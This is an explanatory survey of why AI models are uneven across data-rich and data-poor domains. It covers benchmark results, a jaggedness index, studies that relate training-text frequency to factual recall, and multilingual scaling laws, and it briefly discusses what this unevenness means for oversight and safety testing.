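# Uneven AI capability across data-rich and data-poor domains, and what it means for oversight

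## Uneven capability and how it is measured

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, match the best human experts at some tasks and do much worse than ordinary people at others. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning how much a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. A common explanation is that models do well where training text or checkable practice tasks are plentiful, and worse where both are scarce.

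GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the contrast within one model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 522 questions about pictures and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later reached 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, which is no real difference given margins of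 about four points.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 25 models and found that 53% came from misreading what was visible in a scene, 41% from failing to infer something the scene only implied, and only 5% from errors in reasoning.

### Where competence comes from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict very large amounts of text, which teaches it grammar, facts and habits of reasoning. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A task is checkable when a program can mark the answer right or wrong, by comparing a final number with the reference solution or by running code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training on checkable tasks, explains that the method is appealing because automatic marking takes almost no resources,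 gives the same result every time, and is very hard for a model to game as long as the program checks what the developer actually wants.

Computers can now check mathematical proofs on an enormous scale. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Within a day of the announcement, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checking programs.

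Much other work is fuzzy, meaning there is no agreed or affordable way to check the result. Nobody has a program that can grade whether a reply is helpful or a research plan is wise. For such work, developers usually train a second model on human preferences and use its score as the reward. These cases lack ground truth, an independent way to tell whether an answer or a piece of work is right. A laboratory experiment or a competent native speaker can also supply ground truth, but more slowly and at a higher cost than a program.

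A data-rich domain is a language, subject or kind of work with a lot of material for a model to learn from, and a data-poor domain is one with little. The difference is one of degree. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, sorts languages into tiers partly by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The minimum share for the middle tier is roughly 0.009%. Kyrgyz is just above that minimum but is in the lowest tier because its other signals are weak. The top tier includes only languages for which every major AI company does dedicated training, so a gap between tiers reflects company effort as well as the quantity of text.

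A low-resource language is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. One example is Oshiwambo, which is spoken in Namibia and Angola. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two of its written forms, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not offer the language. The leading general-purpose models will produce plausible Oshiwambo on request, but no benchmark had yet measured its quality. Text is also scarce for subjects in the long tail, the very many topics that each appear only rarely in training text.

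A model can still do well in a data-poor domain through transfer, which is competence gained in one language or domain that carries over to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. The copy trained on competition mathematics with an automatic checker rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, though its training problems contained almost no programming.

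Transfer between human languages is harder to establish. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests the knowledge of a language that teachers need to teach children to read. The leading models exceed 90% in both English and Kiswahili. The two best models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) score 91.7% and 73.0% in English but 51.9% and 40.7% in Kiswahili. The questions come from separate British and Kenyan curricula, so the comparison is rough. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, shows a similar split. On a measure of overlap with reference text, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 37.4 in English and 36.2 in low-resource languages, while two open models of seven and eight billion parameters score about 22 in the low-resource languages. Large models may carry over more from English, or their developers may have gathered more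 text in the smaller languages. Test scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Three explanations for a weak spot

A model may do badly in a domain because it has seen too little text about it, because it had no checkable reward to practise against, or because the tasks are difficult. These explanations often apply to the same domains, so a correlation between scarce text and low scores is weaker evidence than it seems that scarce text is the cause. Adding more text can help distinguish the explanations, since scores should improve more if scarce text is the cause.

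If scarce text is the cause, adding text on the subject should raise the score and narrow the gap to a data-rich subject of equal difficulty. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) defends a broad version of this view, on which the jagged profile arises because training data records some capabilities and not others. Its list of poorly recorded capabilities includes social and common-sense reasoning. That fits the results of Guo and colleagues, where social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, at an average of 24.4% against 34.1% in the other areas. Those results fit the missing-reward explanation equally well, since no simple program marks social judgement either. The scarce-text explanation is also hard to test if people rarely write down how they exercise a skill, because more ordinary text will not help. A test would need text, video or another record that captures the skill.

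If the missing reward is the cause, more text should improve what the model knows about a subject, but its performance should level off below what it reaches in checkable subjects. Adding a usable reward should then raise the score without any change to the text. The experiment by Yin and colleagues bears on this second prediction. Their starting model scored 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation marked by another language model. Training on mathematics with a checker raised the score to 29.9%, and training on checkable questions from many subjects raised it to 35.1%. A related model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3%. Keeping the many-subject questions but replacing the checker with a learned reward raised the score to 47.8%, and using chat prompts instead of those questions raised it to 61.2%.

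However, the same experiment weakens the simplest form of this explanation. The copy trained on chat prompts with a learned reward never saw a reference answer, yet it scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the copy that had practised mathematics with a checker. So a model can improve at a checkable subject without a checker. The learned reward, though, came from a large collection of human preferences, which may also be scarce in a data-poor domain. The models were also small, mostly four billion parameters, and the results could differ in the largest models.

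A model may also fail at a task because the task is difficult, for example because it needs a long chain of correct steps or depends on information that nobody has. If so, extra training text should help little, or should help easy and hard items equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. The same items should also stay hard where data is plentiful, so a model that fails a problem in Kiswahili because the problem is difficult should also fail it in English. Difficulty here means difficulty for the model, which may have little to do with difficulty for people. Participants in the visual test, for example, were unsure of only 63 of the 522 answers, and 85.7% of those 63 were correct. But if the only evidence that a task is difficult for a model is that the model fails it, the explanation is circular. Testing it requires a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in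 a solution, or a comparison of the same question in two languages.

All three causes can operate together. A model with too little pretraining in a subject may learn nothing from later practice, because it earns a reward only when an attempt succeeds. If scores rise after developers add text, that is good evidence that text was scarce, but the other causes may still explain any remaining gap. If scores do not change, scarce text becomes a less likely explanation, and the next thing to try is a better reward.

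A low score can also come from the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a set of unfamiliar interactive games. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation. Without enough elicitation, a test may show a weakness that the model doesn't have.

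### The jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to quantify a model's unevenness by comparing it with people, task by task. Because no person is equally good at everything, they use the average of a human group as the baseline. A model counts as smooth if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as that group.

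For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is the model's distance from the average person in standard deviations. A limit C, for instance 3, then clips extreme values, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot swamp the rest:

z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these distances over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

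J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
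| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values of z, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tests, and its capability is more even because it gained more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

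Morris and colleagues make clear that two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the index depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test no longer exposes a weakness in visual reasoning. A model with full marks on both tests would have distances of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, which comes entirely from the spread of human scores and the tests' upper limits. Replacing the puzzles with the everyday visual questions would raise the index sharply. Guo and colleagues do not give a standard deviation for their human participants, but if it were ten percentage points, GPT-6 Astra would score almost four standard deviations below the human average, which is clipped to −3. With full marks in mathematics, the index would then be 2.75.

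Results also depend on which people set the human baseline. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from experts, since AIME contestants have already qualified through an earlier competition, but the puzzle baseline does not. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tasks by cognitive ability, by practical skill or by what people use models for, and each choice can produce a different profile. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) chooses tasks by cognitive ability, using ten domains drawn from a theory of human abilities, and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of its standard for general intelligence. Overall scores like these measure how capable a model is, which the jaggedness index does not, since a model equally bad at everything has an index of zero.

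The index also does not show why capabilities are uneven. Morris and colleagues suspect that more or different pretraining data may make a model's capabilities more even, and that training on checkable tasks may make them less even, but they do not test either idea.

### What unevenness bears on

Oversight means people, or tools they trust, checking what an AI system does and correcting it. Leverage is an overseer's power to detect errors and change the system's behaviour in response. A reviewer who reads every report still has no leverage if they cannot recognise the flawed ones or cannot get anything changed. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous.

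Uneven capability raises a practical question for each of three groups. Forecasters want to know how soon AI systems will automate AI research, the work of building and improving AI systems. Much of that work is code, which a program can often check, and some of it is fuzzy judgement about what is worth trying. Forecasters therefore need to know whether strength in the checkable part speeds up the whole or weakness in the other parts limits it.

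When a model scores low on a test for a dangerous ability in a language with little text, or in a science with few experts, safety testers have to work out whether the model lacks the ability or whether they could not draw it out or recognise it.

Systems are hard to oversee in data-poor domains because ground truth tends to be scarce where training text is, and the AI tools that might help overseers check the work are likely to be weaker there too. It is unclear whether the gaps in a system's abilities will keep it dependent on people, as Morris and colleagues think possible, or will mainly produce errors that nobody can catch.

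## Counting how often a subject appears in training text

If a model is weak on some subjects because its training text contains too little about them, it should be more accurate on subjects that appear more often. Researchers test this by choosing questions with known answers, counting how often each question's subject appears in the training text, and comparing the counts with the model's scores. The method works on existing models without further training. Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers can count directly for only a few open models. For the rest, they estimate frequency from public sources such as web archives or catalogues of academic papers.

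Some subjects appear a handful of times and others millions of times. Researchers therefore usually compare scores with the logarithm of the count, which rises by one each time the count grows tenfold.

### Early counts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two sets of general-knowledge questions. For a question about the birthplace of the poet Dante, their software looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They assumed that a document with both names probably states the fact that connects them. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents matched, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts were rough, since 33% of a sample of 300 matching documents contained enough to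 answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how well people answered one of the two sets with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did models that received the right passage. The rare questions were therefore no harder to understand, and models without the passage lacked the information.

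Arithmetic showed a similar pattern, which is more surprising because arithmetic follows rules. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. They then tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on multiplying pairs of numbers after two worked examples. It was 77.6 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth, even though the least common numbers also appear millions of times. The difference was 16.8 points for addition. There was almost no difference for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

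In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues extended the method to 34 models that recognise or generate pictures. They searched the models' training images and captions for 4,029 concepts, mostly everyday objects, animals and activities. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples brought roughly the same gain in performance, so steady improvement on a concept takes exponentially more examples. The trend held when they trained a model without the 50 million examples most similar to the test sets.

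### Scholarly references on 24 topics

These studies mostly looked at frequency and model size separately. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined both in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. References suit this purpose because a model must have stored the authors, title and year, which it cannot work out by reasoning, and anyone can look them up.

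The topics came from six fields, with four topics in each, ranging from broad to narrow. The education topics, for example, were education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimated how much training text covers a topic from the number of works listed under it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications. The counts range from 8.6 million for energy to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas.

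The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each one in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of digital identifiers, then compared the title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier. Matches raised the reference's authenticity score and contradictions lowered it. Another language model, Kimi K2, judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance, so a reference gets zero if it is either invented or irrelevant.

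Four people checked 288 of the references by hand and agreed with SourceVerify 94.4% of the time. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper for which the model had got some detail wrong, such as the year. The service never passed an invented reference as real. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the team left Smith's ratings out of these figures. If the service misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, it will somewhat exaggerate the disadvantage of rare topics.

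In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher for topics with more papers. The median rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean topics ranked in exactly the same order by quality and by number of papers. The correlation was close to zero for Grok 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average quality, 0.85, and Smith and colleagues think it was near its ceiling on most topics, which leaves little room for frequency to matter. But it scored only 0.43 on the rarest topic, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

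The smallest models mostly filled in a template. SourceVerify could confirm 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Smith and colleagues also compared papers by how often other works cite them, since a much-cited paper presumably appears more often in training text. Among the references each model recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the larger ones generally recalled less-cited papers, as expected if frequency determines what a model can recall. This comparison is useful because it does not rely on the number of papers per topic.

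### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the trade-off between size and frequency by treating facts as competitors for limited space. Suppose a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. With fewer facts than dimensions, every direction could be at right angles to all the others, and reading out one fact would pick up nothing from the rest. In practice a model meets far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Reading out fact i, with direction vᵢ, then gives

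rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over every other fact j

where the angle brackets measure how much two directions overlap. The first term is the signal from the fact itself, and the sum is interference from the other facts. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a model with 100 times as many dimensions has about a tenth of the overlap between any two facts.

A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal. If f is its frequency, Smith and colleagues assume that the signal has strength fᵇ, for some positive b. The model recalls the fact when the signal is stronger than the interference:

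fᵇ > 1/√N

A rare fact can meet this condition in a larger model but not in a smaller one, even when both were trained on the same text.

Getting from one fact to a whole topic takes three more assumptions. The number of usable dimensions grows as a power of the model's parameter count, P. The frequency of the facts in a topic grows as a power of the number of papers on it, S. And within a topic a few facts are very common while most are rare, following Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ. Smith and colleagues estimate a at 1.23 from OpenAlex's subject categories. The model can then recall facts down to a certain rank and none below it. The share it recalls, Q, is proportional to a power of P multiplied by a power of S, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

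log Q = u log P + v log S + constant

Because this expression can exceed the maximum possible share, Smith and colleagues pass it through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that they chose for convenience. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but don't rule out others, and they did not measure interference inside any of the models.

### The fitted formula

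The main fit uses 16 of the 38 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense models, which use every parameter for every word. With 24 topics each, they supply 384 data points, and the best fit is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Smith and colleagues define P as the parameter count without giving a unit, but the published numbers work only if P is in billions. If P were the full number of parameters, an eight-billion-parameter model would score above 0.999 on every topic.

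The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of papers adds another 18%. A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to the sum in brackets, while a tenfold increase in papers adds 0.46. A model ten times larger can therefore make up for having roughly 1,600 times fewer papers on a topic.

As an example, take climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, and rural school dropout prevention, with 32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum for climate change is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, which the logistic function turns into a quality of 0.26. For the rare topic it is 1.34 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −3.16, or 0.04. Larger models give these predictions:

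| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million papers) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Performance on both topics improves at every step, but the gap between them grows from about 0.2 at 8 billion parameters to almost 0.5 at 405 billion. The gap is widest at around 210 billion, after which the common topic approaches its ceiling and the rare one starts to catch up. So the gap between common and rare subjects can widen even while a model improves on both.

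Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because any unrounded values consistent with the published ones give about 32 to 35 trillion. The statistical uncertainty is larger than this discrepancy. Lowering the size coefficient by its standard error of 0.09, with the others unchanged, raises the answer to about 65 trillion. All of these figures are roughly a hundred times the size of the largest dense model in the fit.

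DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, gives some idea of how well the formula extrapolates. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly what the formula predicts, but 0.43 on the rare topic, well below the predicted 0.56. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, and such models generally scored below the formula's predictions.

In an older extrapolation, Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line for the BLOOM models and got a far larger number. They concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare facts, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵. They used different questions from the newer estimate, so the two results are not directly comparable. All the BLOOM models were also trained on the same text, so the trend line leaves out any gain from better or larger training sets.

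Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 short factual questions, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. That figure is partly a product of the test's design, which builds in some link between size and score. Li sorted the questions into tiers by checking which of six reference models, ordered by capability, could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

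Li's comparison over time is more informative. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall at a given model size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month if recall had kept pace with the general trend in capability per parameter, which by one estimate doubles every three and a half months. Better training methods have apparently greatly reduced the number of parameters needed for reasoning, but not the number needed to store facts. Small models may therefore be especially uneven, reasoning well about subjects on which they know few details.

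### Frequency inside the model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how frequency affects a model's internal workings. For each of 25 kinds of factual relation, they looked for a single linear transformation, a fixed piece of arithmetic, that captures the relation inside the model. For the relation between musicians and their instruments, it would turn the model's internal representation of any musician into its representation of the right instrument. They scored each transformation by using it to edit the model's representation of a subject and checking whether the answer changed as intended, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis.

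These scores correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the two names appeared together in training, but only at 0.66 and 0.59 with the counts of each name alone. The average score passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,100 times for GPT-J (six billion parameters), 2,000 times for OLMo-7B (seven billion) and 4,400 times for OLMo-1B (one billion). The smallest model needed the most repetition, as the interference account predicts, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The effect appeared both early and late in training, so the number of repetitions seems to matter more than when they occur.

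In one exception, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the transformation scored only 0.44. A model can evidently learn some rare facts in a way that this measure does not capture.

### Overlap between training text and tests

Instead of counting subjects, researchers can compare the words in the training text with the words in a test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with a measure called unigram cross-entropy. If q(w) is the share of words in the test that are the word w, and t(w) is its share in the training text, the measure is

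−Σ q(w) log t(w)

The cross-entropy between a test and the training text is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the training text. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four collections of text, using the same training recipe each time. On all ten tests they compared, models did better when their training text had the lower cross-entropy. Nearly every word in the tests appeared in all four collections, so the collections differed in how often those words appeared.

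Test questions that leaked into the training text could cause this kind of overlap. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the collections for 13-word sequences from 12 tests. For nine of the tests, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain the result on most of the tests, though they may have contributed on two of the others. The collections also differ in genre and quality, so comparing them shows only a correlation.

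The measure did not predict which text would produce better scores in grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) similarly found that overlap with the training text helped mostly on tasks that require using language for some purpose, and less on tasks that test its formal rules. So word frequency seems to matter most when a task depends on content, and less when a general rule applies to both familiar and unfamiliar words.

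### How well the counts support the scarce-text explanation

These results all fit the idea that scarce text causes weak performance, but most rely on estimates of how often a subject appears in training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on little-known subjects, uses counts from a public collection of text because most developers do not disclose their own. For that reason, it treats its findings as associations. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a general score for how common a word is in English. Such substitutes are probably reasonable for mainstream English text. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts across five large English collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others. The number of papers on a topic is a rougher substitute, since a model's training text may include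 some papers in full, only the abstracts of others, and nothing from many.

A subject's count also depends on which of its names are included. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In the models with open training data, accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used in the question and, in many cases, also with the subject's total frequency under all its names. Counting only one name can therefore underestimate how often a subject appears. A test question that uses an unfamiliar name can also underestimate how much a model has learned about the subject.

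The rarer topics that Smith and colleagues chose are also narrower, which raises a different problem. Almost any paper about schools is an acceptable reference on education, so a model can list the ten it has memorized best, but far fewer papers are acceptable references on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The number of papers on a topic therefore reflects both how easy the task is and how much text on the topic the model was trained on, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not separate the two. The comparison by citations is less open to this objection, as are Kandpal and colleagues' questions, each of which has one fact as its answer.

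Models of the same size also vary a great deal, even within a family. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, while two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. Some of this variation comes from training text and some from later training, which can make a model more willing to guess or more likely to decline. On Li's test, Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. A formula fitted to many models can therefore be badly wrong about a particular one.

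A more basic challenge is that large models may store many of the rare facts they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to just before the answer and having it continue the passage or answer a question about the next detail. They tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly.

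Frequency mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points.

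This weakens the view that models lack rare facts because they have run out of capacity to store them. It fits better with the interference account, in which a weakly stored fact is present but other facts interfere with its recall. The original passage may supply enough cues to overcome that interference. However, Calderon and colleagues used only Wikipedia, and even its least-read pages cover subjects that are better documented than many research topics. For the strongest models, their results suggest that better elicitation could shrink some apparent gaps in knowledge without any new text.

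Recall is also only part of competence. Razeghi and colleagues got their multiplication results from a model that had not reliably learned the rule, and the effect of frequency nearly disappeared when the rule was very simple. Models that now solve research-level mathematics problems are clearly doing more than repeating common examples. A count of training text may therefore be much better at predicting whether a model can name the papers in a field than whether it can reason about a problem in that field, unless the problem depends on details the model cannot recall.

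With a search tool, a model can look up a fact instead of recalling it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a keyword search, accuracy rose at every level of frequency and most for rare facts, although the search worked slightly less well for those. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend looking up the rarest topics instead of relying on a larger model. Search works only for material that exists in writing, so it can find a subject covered by just thirty-two papers but not unwritten craft knowledge.

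The correlations may partly have other causes. Well-covered subjects may also have clearer sources and more consistent names, and larger models often have better training data, so the size coefficient may include some of the effect of data. Of the rival explanations, missing reward seems the least likely to explain these results, because a program can check a rare fact as easily as a common one. Plain difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the results on the 24 topics than for those on the single-fact questions. Kandpal and colleagues tested for cause directly by deleting documents and retraining a model.

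## Training experiments that change the data

A training experiment can settle whether scarce text causes weak performance, which counting alone cannot do. Researchers change the text, retrain the model with everything else the same, and give both versions the same test. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to some of their questions and retrained, the new model did worse on those questions. Difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the questions did not change.

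The drawback is that these experiments require a lot of computation. By a common estimate, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The largest model in the text-removal experiments below has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²² operations. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which takes at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 280 times as many. An experiment also needs at least two training runs, and often dozens. Most researchers therefore use models far smaller than the ones the public uses.

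Small models often do no better than chance on exam questions, whatever text they were trained on, so researchers usually measure their loss instead. Loss is how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. A lower loss generally goes with greater skill, but it does not show which questions a model can answer.

### Mixing languages

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They took the text from a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages and measured loss in 48 of those languages. Some runs used text in one language, some used two, and others used mixtures of up to 420.

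They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss in one target language, and N is again the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the added loss from a small model and from too little text. A and B set the size of these terms, α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the amount of text grow, and all four come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

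D is now the effective amount of text, which gives other languages partial credit:

D = S(Dₜ) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τᵣ S(Dᵣ)

Dₜ is the number of tokens in the target language. Dᵢ is the number in each of the three languages that most often accompany it in the training mixtures, and Dᵣ is the number in all other languages. Each τ converts tokens from other languages into an equivalent number of target-language tokens. If τ is 0.2, five tokens from another language count as one token of the target language.

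S reduces the value of repeated text. If a language has U unique tokens, S(D) equals D until the model has read all of them once. After that,

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However often the model rereads the text, S stays below U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 1, for example, endless repetition would never be worth more than twice the unique text. Developers cannot get around a shortage of text simply by using it again, and in the experiments the returns for Hindi and Swahili fell off after many repetitions.

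Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version that combined all the other languages into one group explained 66%, and an older law based only on the amount of text in the target language explained 61%.

In models trained on only one language, loss fell at a similar rate for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili as model size and the amount of training text increased. This is evidence against the idea that models are weak in some languages mainly because those languages are harder to learn, although six languages is a small sample.

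Adding languages to a model of fixed size made it worse at each one. For K languages with equal shares of the text, the fitted law is

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / Dₜ^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, and the other constants have the same roles as before but newly fitted values. The exponent φ is 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages increases the penalty for a small model. The exponent ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model is also trained on others. A developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages with no increase in loss, which is about 32% less text per language. Low-resource languages rarely get an equal share in practice, so these figures probably describe them less well.

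To find out which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues compared two-billion-parameter models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. If the single-language model reads d tokens and the two-language model needs b tokens to reach the same loss, the transfer score is

(2d − b) / d

If the second language doesn't help, the model needs twice as much text in total and the score is zero. In the experiment, d was 42 billion tokens, so a model that needed only 63 billion in total would score 0.5. A negative score means the second language interferes.

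The resulting table covers 38 by 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 of them directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation. In the main version of the table, which has 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of them, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Closely related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so on average even languages that shared a script interfered with each other more than they helped. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language.

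How much training on one language helped with another did not predict how much training on the second helped with the first, except among languages that share a family and a script. A low-resource language is therefore in a much better position if it has a well-documented relative in the same script.

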